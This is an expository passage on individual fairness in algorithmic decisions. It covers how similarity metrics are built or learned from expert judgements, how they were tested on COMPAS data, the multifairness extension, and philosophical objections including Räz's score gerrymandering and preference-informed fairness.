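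### Starting points for a metric

Many organisations already use something like a similarity metric. Lenders rely on credit scores, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to publish these measures. A regulator could then define the distance between two borrowers as the difference between their credit scores, suitably scaled. However, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) warn in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that credit scores may reflect past discrimination, in which case a better metric might need human judgement.

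Another starting point was AALIM, a cardiology project that helped doctors make diagnoses by finding earlier patients with similar heart sounds, scans and reports. Dwork and colleagues hoped insurers could one day use such information to treat people with similar health alike, but AALIM did not yet provide the distances their method needs.

They also considered letting the users of a website choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting different attributes. One user might want the site to ignore age, and another might want it to ignore health. They left open whether this makes sense. If two users choose different metrics, it is unclear which one should limit how differently the site treats them.

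Where no suitable measure exists, a regulator could ask experts to judge how similar two people are. Experts' time is expensive, and even a modest population contains millions of pairs. Dwork and colleagues therefore asked how few of these judgments are needed to estimate the distance between every pair to within a chosen factor. They pointed to known methods for summarising large sets of distances, but did not solve the problem.

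### Why comparisons across groups matter most

Machine learning may be able to estimate distances within a group, but Dwork and colleagues thought comparing people from different groups could require human insight. The same record can mean different things in different groups, as it did for the economics students.

"Fairness through awareness" suggests metric labelling. The regulator first builds a metric for the majority, then uses human knowledge to match each member of the minority to a member of the majority. A minority member's distance from anyone in the majority is their match's distance from that person. If a minority applicant's match has a score of 0.7, that applicant is 0.1 from a majority applicant with a score of 0.8. The matches resemble the stand-ins in fair affirmative action, but here the regulator picks them because they seem accurate, whether or not they lead to parity.

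Mistakes in these comparisons directly affect group outcomes. By the Earthmover theorem, the largest gap a Lipschitz rule can create between two groups depends on the distances between members of different groups, not on distances within a group. If a regulator overstates every cross-group distance by 0.1, and none of them exceeds 1, the largest permitted gap rises by 10 percentage points.

### Learning from a fair-minded judge

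Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, considered how much to ask an expert. The expert, whom she calls an arbiter, has no explicit biases and knows enough about the task to recognise who is similar to whom, but doesn't have to explain these judgements or describe the metric.

The designer can ask whether one person is more like a second person or a third, which is fairly easy to answer, or ask for the distance between two people as a number, which is much harder to answer consistently. Ilvento's method uses many comparison questions and few that require a numerical distance.

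It relies on the fact that only overestimated distances can lead to violations of the Lipschitz condition. If an estimate never exceeds the true distance, any rule that is fair under the estimated metric is also fair under the true one. Ilvento calls such an estimate a submetric. Underestimates restrict the lender more than necessary, so the estimates should be as close to the true distances as possible without exceeding them.

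The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Pick one person $r$ as a representative.
2. Use the easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from $r$.
3. Ask for the distances from $r$ to the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the first person's distance.
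4. Estimate the distance between any two people $x$ and $y$ as the difference between their distances from $r$:

$$d_r(x,y)=|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|$$

By the triangle inequality, this difference can't exceed the true distance between $x$ and $y$. Rounding in the third step adds an error of at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.1, the designer needs about 10,000 easy answers and at most about 140 hard ones. Asking for every distance directly would take 499,500 hard answers.

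But the estimate is zero for any two people at the same distance from $r$, even if they are far from each other. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0.3 from $r$ but in opposite directions, they may be 0.6 apart. The estimate falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from $r$ to the nearer of the two people, so a representative only 0.05 from $x$ would give an estimate of at least 0.5 for the same pair. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair, which still can't exceed the true distance except through rounding.

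Picking representatives at random works if people are tightly clustered. In one of Ilvento's illustrations, 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. Her formula then requires about 155 random representatives to be 95% sure that each person in that 31% has one within 0.3. But a representative 0.3 away can lead to an underestimate of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests that in practice a designer could choose each new representative far from the earlier ones.

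The method also has to estimate distances for people the arbiter has never seen. Ilvento assumes that, for each representative and each of a few chosen distances, an algorithm can learn to predict from a person's features whether they are within that distance of the representative. Combining these predictions gives an estimated metric that rarely overstates a distance by more than the largest gap between the chosen distances. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which could fail if the arbiter's judgements have no simple relation to the recorded features.

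Ilvento argues that the true metric may be simpler than the data. An arbiter who compares college applicants can't keep two whole files in mind, and probably judges them on a few qualities, such as talent and work ethic. This is plausible, but such a shortcut could also be a stereotype.

Her main results assume one arbiter, or several who always agree, whose answers are consistent and never change. She also analyses a more realistic arbiter who can call a comparison too close to decide and whose numerical answers contain errors of limited size. With this arbiter, the number of hard questions no longer grows with the number of people, but the estimated distances are less accurate. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on people.

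### Learning how much each feature should count

Other methods assume a particular form for the metric. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}K(x-y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are lists of two people's features and the matrix $K$ determines how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. In the simplest case, $K$ just gives each feature a weight. If the weight is 4 for income and 0 for postcode, a difference of 0.1 in income puts people 0.2 apart, and a difference in postcode makes no difference at all.

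*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods for learning the similarity metric. FACE starts from groups of people who should count as comparable. It finds the directions in which members of the same group differ most, and builds a metric that ignores those directions. For instance, if experts group applicants who have similar finances but live in different places, the metric will ignore location. EXPLORE uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not, and chooses the metric that best fits the labels.

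The metrics improved fairness on three tasks. Both methods are meant as a first stage, after which a developer trains a model to satisfy individual fairness under the learned metric. The methods depend on well-chosen examples. If the applicants in each FACE group also differed in their ability to repay, the metric could ignore that difference too.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a Mahalanobis distance from the easy kind of question alone, and allow for mistakes in the answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. When an expert has to say whether person $i$ is more like $j$ or $k$, the model gives the chance of answering $k$ as

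$$\frac{e^{d^2(i,j)}}{e^{d^2(i,j)}+e^{d^2(i,k)}}$$

If the squared distances to $j$ and $k$ are 3 and 1, the expert answers $k$, the correct choice, 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert picks each one half the time.

The algorithm looks for the matrix $K$ that makes the observed answers most likely. It uses gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps but could get stuck far from the best matrix if it starts from a bad one. Olson and colleagues therefore first use an existing ranking method to estimate the distances between all pairs of people, then calculate a starting matrix from those distances. They prove that, with enough people, this starting matrix is close enough to the true one for gradient descent to work. After $T$ steps with $n$ people, the remaining error is at most proportional to $e^{-T}+1/n$.

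In experiments, the estimates approached the true matrix, and models trained to be fair under the estimated metric were about as fair under the true one. But the method needs many answers. The proof assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of the number of people. At a share of 1%, that is about 9,700 answers for 100 people and about 10 million for 1,000.

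A harder problem is the scale of the metric. Comparisons show who is closer to whom, but not how far apart people are in absolute terms. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale comes from how consistently the experts answer. Suppose two panels favor the same answer to every question, but on one question the first panel gives that answer 73% of the time and the second 88%. The difference in squared distance is then twice as large in the model fitted to the second panel. If it is twice as large for every question, all the second panel's distances are about 1.4 times as large, and the Lipschitz condition allows differences in treatment that are 1.4 times as large too. But more consistent answers are no reason to treat people more differently. A regulator would still have to set the scale separately, as the hard questions do in Ilvento's method.

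*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) describes a way to ask people about the scale without asking for distances. In one study, ten annotators decided whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people similarly in each of 500 pairs of defendants from each community. The researchers fitted a metric to the majority's answers so that two people have a 99% chance of counting as similar at distance 0 and a 50% chance at distance 1. In a second study, 60 respondents saw pairs that were already similar under this metric, together with the two risk scores, and made 12,000 judgements about whether the difference between the scores was acceptable. But the 30 Black respondents judged only Black defendants and the 30 White respondents judged only White defendants, so their answers can't provide the distances between the groups.

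### Judges who disagree, and judges who share a bias

Human raters disagree widely. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked people who reported having served on a jury to assess 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. Twenty participants passed the quality checks. They rated each defendant's likelihood of committing another crime within two years on a five-point scale, and decided whether to grant bail. On average, they granted bail to 19% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 77% of such defendants and at least one granted it to none.

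The researchers then learned Mahalanobis distances from the ratings, using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing. They assumed that someone who gives two defendants the same risk rating regards them as similar. The learned metrics were only slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting ratings from a defendant's nearest neighbours. They were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants was closer to a third.

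When the researchers instead learned a metric from the COMPAS tool's own scores, it improved only slightly on ordinary distance. Across the full range of comparisons, ordinary distance gave the wrong order 40% of the time and the best learned metric 38%. When the scores differed more, the error fell from 35% to 30% at best. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so even the best learned metric captured only part of the similarity reflected in the scores.

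Risk ratings also may not reveal what people think is fair. If a participant rates Black defendants as riskier than White defendants with the same record, the resulting metric will place the two groups further apart.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises this as a general objection to learning metrics from human judgements. Psychologists have found that people have systematic biases, often without being aware of them. Averaging the answers of many arbiters reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the arbiters share. Suppose each arbiter overstates distances between two groups by 0.1 and also makes random errors of about 0.2. Averaging 100 arbiters reduces the random error to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.1. By the earlier calculation, that bias lets a lender widen the largest gap between the groups by 10 percentage points.

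Ilvento's assumption that the arbiter has no explicit biases doesn't deal with this problem, and neither does the Bradley–Terry model, which treats mistakes as random. Fleisher adds that if the supposed implicit biases were really explicit ones that people conceal, they would distort the metric just as much.

Fleisher's remedy is to combine individual fairness with group measures, which can reveal bias that shows up only in the aggregate. If a learned metric places two groups far apart, a regulator can at least see the resulting gap in approvals and investigate. But the regulator can't tell from the gap alone whether the arbiters were biased or the groups differ in ways that matter for the task.

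Publishing the metric also helps, as long as people can understand it. With a Mahalanobis distance, a critic could see that the metric gives weight to postcode and ask why. A bias spread thinly over hundreds of features would be harder to spot.

Researchers can also check the metric against further judgements. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment that shows people pairs of defendants who are very similar according to a similarity function but have very different risk scores. If the function is good, people should usually find the difference in scores unfair. The experimenters can compare a function that includes race with one that leaves it out, and drop race if including it gives significantly worse results. This tests whether a function matches people's views, so it can expose a poor choice of features but not a prejudice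 that the participants share.

Fleisher accepts that ethics requires human judgement. Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they rely on intuitions about particular cases, and they usually respond by checking those intuitions against general principles and revising whichever seems less secure. A regulator could do this too, but it would then be correcting the arbiters' answers as well as collecting them.

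### Asking which pairs deserve equal treatment

It may be easier to do without numerical distances. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, doubt that experts can judge how similar two people are, but think they can often say who is equally deserving. They record these judgements in a graph that links each pair of people who should get similar treatment. The graph can be incomplete, and it needs to cover only a small sample of the people in the training data.

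Such a graph can include links between groups. For example, experts could link people with the same rank within their own groups, which is the kind of similarity that Xu and Strohmer's adjustment respects. That choice assumes that the two groups are equally deserving overall. If the groups are the same size and every linked pair gets equal treatment, the result is parity between the groups.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) lets a person comparing two people, A and B, require that A do at least as well as B, that B do at least as well as A, or that the two get equal treatment. The person can also impose no requirement. The paper illustrates the one-sided requirement with the 2018 US Open tennis final, in which the umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him. The former player James Blake wrote that he had said worse without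 a penalty, which implies that Williams should have been treated at least as well as he was, but not necessarily the same. These requirements don't have to obey the triangle inequality, and different people's requirements can conflict.

An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that meets these requirements. It may be impossible to meet them all exactly, so the designer sets two limits. The first, $\gamma$, is the largest acceptable difference in chances for any pair. The second, $\eta$, limits the average excess over $\gamma$, giving more weight to requirements that more people support. If Blake escapes a penalty 80% of the time and Williams 50% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2.

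The algorithm works like a repeated game between two players. One chooses a model, and the other increases the penalty for violating whichever requirements that model violates. The average of the models over many rounds comes close to the best possible compromise if the first player can solve ordinary classification problems with adjustable penalties for errors.

Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 undergraduates and 5,829 COMPAS records. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and decided which pairs should get equal predictions. The descriptions included each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether they had reoffended. The students received no guidance about fairness, so one could ignore race while another could discount the criminal records of Black defendants on the grounds that the police watch them more closely.

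The researchers trained a separate model for each student and found that the loss of accuracy from meeting the requirements varied widely. For some students, a slight loss of accuracy made the model much fairer by their own standards. For others, the algorithm could do little better than a mix of the most accurate model and random guessing.

The number of requirements a student imposed explained part of this variation. At a $\gamma$ of 0.3, its correlation with the error rate was 0.69. But among students who imposed about 16 requirements, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. The number of requirements that demanded equal predictions for someone who reoffended and someone who did not had a weaker correlation with error, 0.49, even though these requirements seem the most likely to raise error.

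Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 requirements, treating the students as a panel. Enforcing every requirement reduced accuracy as much as it could. But the most accurate model, which had no fairness constraint, violated the average requirement by only about 25%, which the researchers took to mean that roughly a quarter of the requirements caused all the difficulty.

When the students' views were enforced more strictly, the gap between Black and White defendants in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) tended to be smaller. This link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. The results were measured on the training records, and the researchers presented the study as preliminary.

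Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, study a system that makes decisions in rounds and uses human feedback on fairness to improve as it runs. They assume little about how people judge similarity, because those judgements may not fit any metric. An earlier online method by Gillen and colleagues also learned from reported violations, but assumed that a Mahalanobis distance determined what counted as a violation.

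An algorithm can also extend a few similarity judgements to more pairs. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for data that form a network, such as the users and items on a website. The method trains a model to give similar results to pairs with a known similarity, uses what the model has learned to predict which other pairs are similar, and repeats. A missing label might mean that two people are different or that nobody has compared them, so the method treats such pairs as unknown. It also adds some links at random, because otherwise it would almost never reach people with no known links. In tests on six networks, the method improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high. However, a wrong early guess can become the basis for later ones.

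### Extending the guarantee to new people

The 43 students gave 2,150 answers, but the defendants form about 17 million pairs. A model that satisfies every requirement in a sample may still violate the Lipschitz condition elsewhere. If it treats one pair in 100,000 unfairly, for instance, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain no violation 99% of the time.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that exact individual fairness on a training set doesn't carry over to the whole population, even when the metric is known, and that requiring it can make even simple learning tasks computationally intractable. They therefore allow the condition to fail for a small fraction of random pairs of people. This weaker guarantee extends to new people, and they give efficient algorithms for learning accurate linear and logistic models that satisfy it.

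A small fraction of pairs can still include every comparison that matters to a particular person. Among 10,000 people, a tolerance of 1% allows about 500,000 unfair pairs. Slightly fewer pairs than that include at least one member of a given group of 50. The system could therefore treat all 50 differently from everyone who resembles them and stay within the limit.

Jung and colleagues prove a similar result for their method. With enough people and enough judged pairs, the average excess in the sample is close to the average excess in the population. This result is also about averages, so it doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any particular person.

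### Similar treatment on average, over many sets of pairs

Kim and colleagues try to control where the violations can fall. They start with a collection of sets of pairs. One set might contain every pair of a Black and a White applicant, and another every pair of a Black and a White applicant who both have long credit histories. For each set $C$, the average difference in treatment must not exceed the average distance by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

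$$\mathop{\mathrm{average}}_{(x,y)\in C}|f(x)-f(y)|\;\le\;\mathop{\mathrm{average}}_{(x,y)\in C}d(x,y)+\tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$, such as their chance of getting a loan. Kim and colleagues call this condition metric multifairness. If every pair of people had its own set, it would be the Lipschitz condition with a small tolerance.

The choice of sets matters a great deal. Suppose groups $P$ and $Q$ each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 are qualified in $P$ and 20 in $Q$. The metric puts two applicants at distance 0 if they are equally qualified and at distance 1 otherwise, and $\tau$ is 0.05. A random member of $P$ and a random member of $Q$ differ in qualification 68% of the time, so the average distance between the groups is 0.68.

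If the only set contains all pairs across the two groups, the lender can give everyone in $P$ a 73% chance of a loan and everyone in $Q$ no chance. Unqualified members of $P$ then do better than qualified members of $Q$, which is the danger Kim and colleagues describe. Adding a second set, with all pairs of qualified applicants from different groups, rules this out. The average distance in that set is zero, so the average difference in treatment can be at most 5 percentage points. The table shows one permitted rule in each case.

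| | Chance of a loan with one set | Chance of a loan with both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 80 qualified members of P | 73% | 100% |
| 20 unqualified members of P | 73% | 0% |
| 20 qualified members of Q | 0% | 100% for 19 people, 0% for one |
| 80 unqualified members of Q | 0% | 0% |
| All of P | 73% | 80% |
| All of Q | 0% | 19% |

Qualified applicants in $Q$ now have nearly the same approval rate as those in $P$. But the lender can still refuse one qualified applicant in $Q$ outright. It then treats that person differently from all 80 qualified members of $P$, which affects 80 of the 1,600 pairs in the second set, exactly the 5% the tolerance allows. The Lipschitz condition would forbid this, because the rejected applicant is at distance zero from 99 people who are certain to get a loan.

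Individuals keep some protection when a set contains only similar people. In the second set, the two people in at least three-quarters of the pairs must have chances within 20 percentage points of each other, or the average difference would exceed 5 points. With many such overlapping sets, most people will belong to several pairs that get similar treatment.

The average distance in a set, plus $\tau$, limits the gap between the average outcomes of the two groups the set compares. This limit is usually looser than the Earthmover distance, because it averages over all pairs and not just the closest matches. In the example, the Earthmover distance is 0.6, so a Lipschitz rule could create a gap of at most 60 points, compared with 73 under the average-distance limit with only one set. Its advantage is that it also covers smaller groups within $P$ and $Q$ if the collection includes them.

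The method needs distances for only a random sample of pairs, and these distances can contain random errors. The number of pairs required grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. Halving $\tau$ quadruples it. The number required is also inversely proportional to the share of pairs in the smallest set, which is a problem for small minorities. If a group makes up 1% of the population, only one random pair in 10,000 has both members in the group. A regulator that supplies the distances can compensate by sampling more of these pairs.

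Kim and colleagues don't assume any particular form for the metric, and their method works even when no algorithm could learn the metric. Their algorithm repeatedly checks the sets for violations. If it finds one, it adjusts the model to reduce the violation, and otherwise to improve accuracy. A bank can also use the algorithm to correct a finished model's predictions without its training data.

The "computationally-bounded awareness" in the paper's title refers to how the sets are chosen. To keep the number of samples manageable, the collection contains only sets that a simple procedure can pick out, such as a short decision tree applied to people's features. This limits who gets protection. If nothing in the lender's data distinguishes the qualified members of $Q$ from the unqualified ones, no set in the collection will consist of qualified applicants, and the lender can go on refusing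 them.

### Use in practice

There is little evidence that organisations use any of these methods to make real decisions. In 2020, Bechavod, Jung and Wu called the lack of metrics a major obstacle to wide adoption, and in 2026 Olson and colleagues still described it as the bottleneck that had prevented wide adoption. Salganik and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect complete similarity information, because experts' judgements are costly and large networks have too many pairs to compare.

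Auditing may be a more realistic use of the metric than training. Dwork and colleagues note that a metric can help to certify or detect unfairness in an existing system, even if it depends on information that the system doesn't have. To find violations, an auditor needs reliable distances for only some pairs of individuals.

The human studies also involved few of the people whom these decisions affect. Jung and colleagues warn that their student participants had no stake in COMPAS and that nobody should change the tool based on the students' answers. They suggest asking prison inmates instead, but leave that study for later because inmates are hard to reach.

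## Objections to similar treatment as a definition of fairness

Fleisher argues that even if a regulator overcame all these difficulties and published a similarity metric that everyone accepted, a system could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still be unfair. Fleisher accepts individual fairness as a useful test for unfairness, but not as a definition of fairness. Dwork and colleagues are open to this criticism because they wrote that they "capture fairness" with the principle of similar treatment.

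### Treating everyone equally badly

If similar treatment were the definition of fairness, no system that treats similar people similarly could be unfair. Fleisher offers two counterexamples. In one, a system advises a college to reject every applicant. This treats everyone the same, so the condition holds under any metric, but applicants who would have done well at the college have good reason to complain. In the other, the makers of a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending start with scores that satisfy the condition, then raise them all by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between the scores don't change, so the condition still holds.

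The second example depends on how you compare people's chances. Suppose two defendants have a 50% and a 45% chance of bail, and both chances fall by 40 percentage points, to 10% and 5%. The total variation distance between their outcome distributions is still 0.05. But the first defendant goes from being 1.11 times as likely as the second to get bail to being twice as likely, which the log-ratio version of the condition may forbid. Denying bail to everyone satisfies both versions.

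One reply is that these systems are unjust or harmful, but not unfair. Fleisher doubts that fairness and justice are so distinct, since in John Rawls's influential theory justice is fairness. It would also be normal for a rejected applicant to call such a system "unfair".

A better reply is that Dwork and colleagues were trying to prevent discrimination, which requires some people to do worse than others. Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that rejecting everyone need not put any group at a relative disadvantage. This reply defends the condition as a safeguard against discrimination but gives up the claim that it defines fairness. The 2012 proposal also uses the condition only as a constraint on a vendor with its own aims, and a college that wants students would lose by rejecting everyone. This incentive offers less protection with the risk scores, because whoever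 sets them may lose nothing when a court detains people needlessly.

Similar treatment may not even be necessary for fairness. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who objected in 2018 that a distance-based rule would forbid a minimum driving age, because two people born a day apart can fall on opposite sides of it. "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) proposes randomising decisions around cut-offs, but few people would want a lottery to decide whether a teenager may drive.

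### The moral judgement inside the metric

Fleisher next objects that the definition is circular. A similarity metric should count only the differences that it is fair to count. Choosing those differences already requires a judgement about fairness, so you need to know a good deal about what is fair before you can apply the condition.

Fleisher compares two universities that use an algorithm to select students who will succeed. At the first, racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back, so the algorithm predicts success more accurately by favouring White applicants. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to test preparation. It might treat a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a White applicant who scored 1400. Each university can produce a metric under which its system satisfies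 the Lipschitz condition. Most people will see a moral difference between the two systems, but similarity doesn't explain it.

Philosophers have made the same complaint about the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which goes back to Aristotle. They call the maxim empty because most disputes are about which cases are alike.

Dwork and colleagues wanted the similarity metric to be public and, in words that Räz quotes, "open to discussion and continual refinement". On this view, the metric records moral judgements that people have already made, and the condition that similar individuals be treated similarly applies those judgements consistently to everyone. Fleisher finds this view promising as an account of the condition's purpose, but not as a defence of the condition as a definition of fairness.

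The condition also gives some guidance, because it can reveal inconsistent judgements. An admissions committee that judges applicant A to be similar to B, and B to be similar to C, has limited how differently it can treat A and C. If it thinks A and C deserve very different treatment, it has to revise one of these judgements, though the condition doesn't determine which.

### Values that no single number can combine

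Even people who agree on which values matter may be unable to weigh them against each other. In Fleisher's example, a college cares about academic achievement and about its community. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity, while Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them, even after Claire retakes the test and gets 1320.

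This seems reasonable, but it implies the two applicants weren't exactly tied before. If they had been, the extra 20 points would have decided between them. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable.

To see why this is a problem for a metric, imagine an ideal applicant, Alice, and measure how far each of the others is from her. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three applicants and $C^+$ for Claire with her new score. Since the committee ranks neither Bridget nor Claire closer to the ideal, before or after the retake, the distances would have to satisfy

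$$d(A,B)=d(A,C),\qquad d(A,B)=d(A,C^+),\qquad d(A,C^+)<d(A,C)$$

The first two equations make $d(A,C)$ and $d(A,C^+)$ equal, which contradicts the third. Fleisher concludes that no metric can represent the committee's values accurately. Measures such as statistical parity avoid the problem because they require only people's group membership and the rate of each outcome.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a ranking that leaves some pairs of people unranked. But a ranking doesn't measure how different two people are, so it would set a less precise limit on how differently they may be treated.

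Another response is to use the lowest reasonable distance for each pair, erring low as Ilvento's method for learning a metric does. If reasonable people could put Bridget and Claire anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 apart, the regulator can use 0.05. This works well if comparisons between the values are vague, as the philosopher John Broome has argued they are in such cases, but it doesn't help if no number is defensible.

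### Gerrymandering the scores

Dwork and colleagues showed that a firm can satisfy statistical parity while treating people within a group unfairly. Räz shows that someone can manipulate individual fairness too, and calls this gerrymandering, after the redrawing of electoral districts for political advantage.

If scores, such as ratings of how suitable people are for a job, satisfy the Lipschitz condition, then applying a function $\phi$ that never moves two scores farther apart produces new scores that also satisfy it. Räz uses two such functions to target an interval of scores from $t$ to $t'$ in which one group is concentrated.

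A local contraction gives everyone in the interval the lowest score in it, and moves everyone above it down by the interval's length:

$$\phi(r)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } r<t\\ t & \text{if } t\le r\le t'\\ r-(t'-t) & \text{if } r>t'\end{cases}$$

A folding map reverses the order of the people in the interval and moves everyone above it down by twice the interval's length:

$$\phi(r)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } r<t\\ 2t-r & \text{if } t\le r\le t'\\ r-2(t'-t) & \text{if } r>t'\end{cases}$$

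The second function is like folding a strip of paper marked with the scores. Folding can bring two marks closer together but can't move them farther apart.

The theorem compares two groups, $a$ and $b$. Suppose that group $a$ is at least as concentrated as group $b$ at every score in the interval, and that the groups have the same share of members above it. Then either function lowers group $a$'s average score by at least as much as group $b$'s. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the densities of the groups' scores, the contraction lowers group $a$'s average by an extra

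$$\int_t^{t'}(r-t)\,\big(f_a(r)-f_b(r)\big)\,dr$$

and the fold lowers it by twice as much. The extra loss is greater than zero if group $a$ is strictly more concentrated over some part of the interval.

The proof adds up the losses in each range. Nobody below the interval loses anything, and everyone above it loses the same amount. The groups have equal shares above the interval, so the losses there cancel out. Within the interval, someone with score $r$ loses $r-t$ under the contraction and $2(r-t)$ under the fold, and group $a$ has more members there.

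For example, suppose both groups have an average score of 0.47, made up as follows. The scores between 0.4 and 0.6 are evenly spread.

| | Share of group $a$ | Share of group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.1 | 30% | 0% |
| Score of 0.3 | 0% | 60% |
| Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| Score of 0.8 | 30% | 30% |
| Average at first | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average after contraction | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average after folding | 0.27 | 0.33 |

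The groups' averages were equal before the fold and differ by 0.06 after it, yet the fold satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The fold also ranks the less suitable people in the interval above the more suitable ones. If each group has 100 members, it reverses the order of 780 pairs within the interval in group $a$ and 45 in group $b$. An employer who then hires from the top of the interval will get group $a$'s weaker candidates, which sets up the self-fulfilling prophecy described in the 2012 catalogue.

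This kind of manipulation has limits, because the altered scores still satisfy the Lipschitz condition and so the Earthmover theorem applies. If the metric is the difference between people's original scores, the groups in the example are 0.12 apart, and no manipulation can separate their averages by more than that. Räz also notes that someone who wants to hurt group $a$ has to accept harm to group $b$, which loses 0.14 on average in the fold, and that they gain nothing from the method when the groups' scores have the same distribution. Requiring scores to keep their original order would prevent folding but not contraction, which only creates ties.

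### Metrics that permit almost anything

Someone who can choose the metric may be able to make any rule count as fair. Under the discrete metric, two people are at distance 0 if their recorded features are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. If the data include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a photograph, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else. Räz proves that every rule then satisfies individual fairness, provided that the measure of difference in treatment never exceeds 1, as with total variation.

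Räz also considers a metric based on what the system is trying to predict. Two loan applicants are at distance 0 if they have exactly the same chance of repaying, and at distance 1 otherwise. When records are detailed, few applicants will have exactly the same chance. The condition would let a bank treat applicants with chances of 70.1% and 70.2% completely differently.

No sensible regulator would choose either metric. But Räz points out that the same problem can be more or less severe, depending on how much weight a metric gives to features that single people out. Suppose a metric adds up differences across 500 features, and two typical people differ by 0.01 on each. The distance between them is then 5, so under total variation the condition doesn't limit how differently they can be treated.

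Dwork and colleagues could answer that this is why they wanted the metric to be public, since anyone could see that a metric based on fingerprints was absurd. Räz agrees that people should state their assumptions about fairness openly, but questions why they should have to state them as distances. An earlier version of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) offered "Leibniz fairness" as an alternative, under which someone decides the right chances for each person individually, taking into account merit, group membership and anything else that matters. This leaves no room for manipulation, but it is an ideal rather than a usable test, because adding one person could mean reconsidering everyone else. The published version drops the idea and recommends combining individual and group measures, and preserving the order of scores where order matters.

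### When people want different things

In the examples so far, everyone wants the same outcome, such as a loan or a place at college. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) considers cases where people want different things. In one example, a university gives each student an interview with one of three employers, X, Y and Z. Three students are equally qualified, but the first prefers X, the second Y and the third Z. The Lipschitz condition requires all three to have the same chances of each interview, so the university can't give each student their first choice.

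Requiring the same chances for similar students can greatly reduce the total value they receive. If three students each have a different first choice, which they value at 1, and value the other options at 0, giving everyone their first choice is worth 3 in total, while any set of chances that is the same for all three is worth only 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the ratio between these totals can be as high as the number of outcomes. A decision-maker who has to choose one set of chances for everyone may also choose what the majority likes, which disadvantages the minority the condition was meant to protect.

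Economists have another standard, envy-freeness, under which nobody may prefer someone else's outcome to their own. It allows each student to have their first choice, but it ignores qualifications. If a university gave one student an interview with X and refused one to a student with much lower grades who also wanted it, the second student would envy the first, and the university would violate envy-freeness.

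Preference-informed individual fairness relaxes both standards. Write $\pi(i)$ for person $i$'s chances of each outcome, and $p\succeq_i q$ if $i$ likes the chances $p$ at least as much as $q$. For every pair of people $i$ and $j$, there must be some alternative set of chances $p^{i;j}$ such that

$$D\big(p^{i;j},\pi(j)\big)\le d(i,j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(i)\succeq_i p^{i;j}$$

In other words, $i$ must like their treatment at least as much as some treatment close enough to $j$'s to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. For example, suppose $j$ has a 90% chance of seeing X and a 10% chance of no interview, and $i$ is 0.1 away. The Lipschitz condition would give $i$ at least an 80% chance of seeing X. If $i$ values X at 1, Y at 0.85 and no interview at 0, the university can instead guarantee $i$ an interview with Y, which $i$ prefers to an 80% chance of seeing X.

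Every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies preference-informed individual fairness, and so does every envy-free rule. If people judge their chances by expected value, the constraints are still linear, so the linear program in "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) can be extended to include them. But the extended program has to find an alternative set of chances for every ordered pair of people, which means about 100 million alternatives for 10,000 people.

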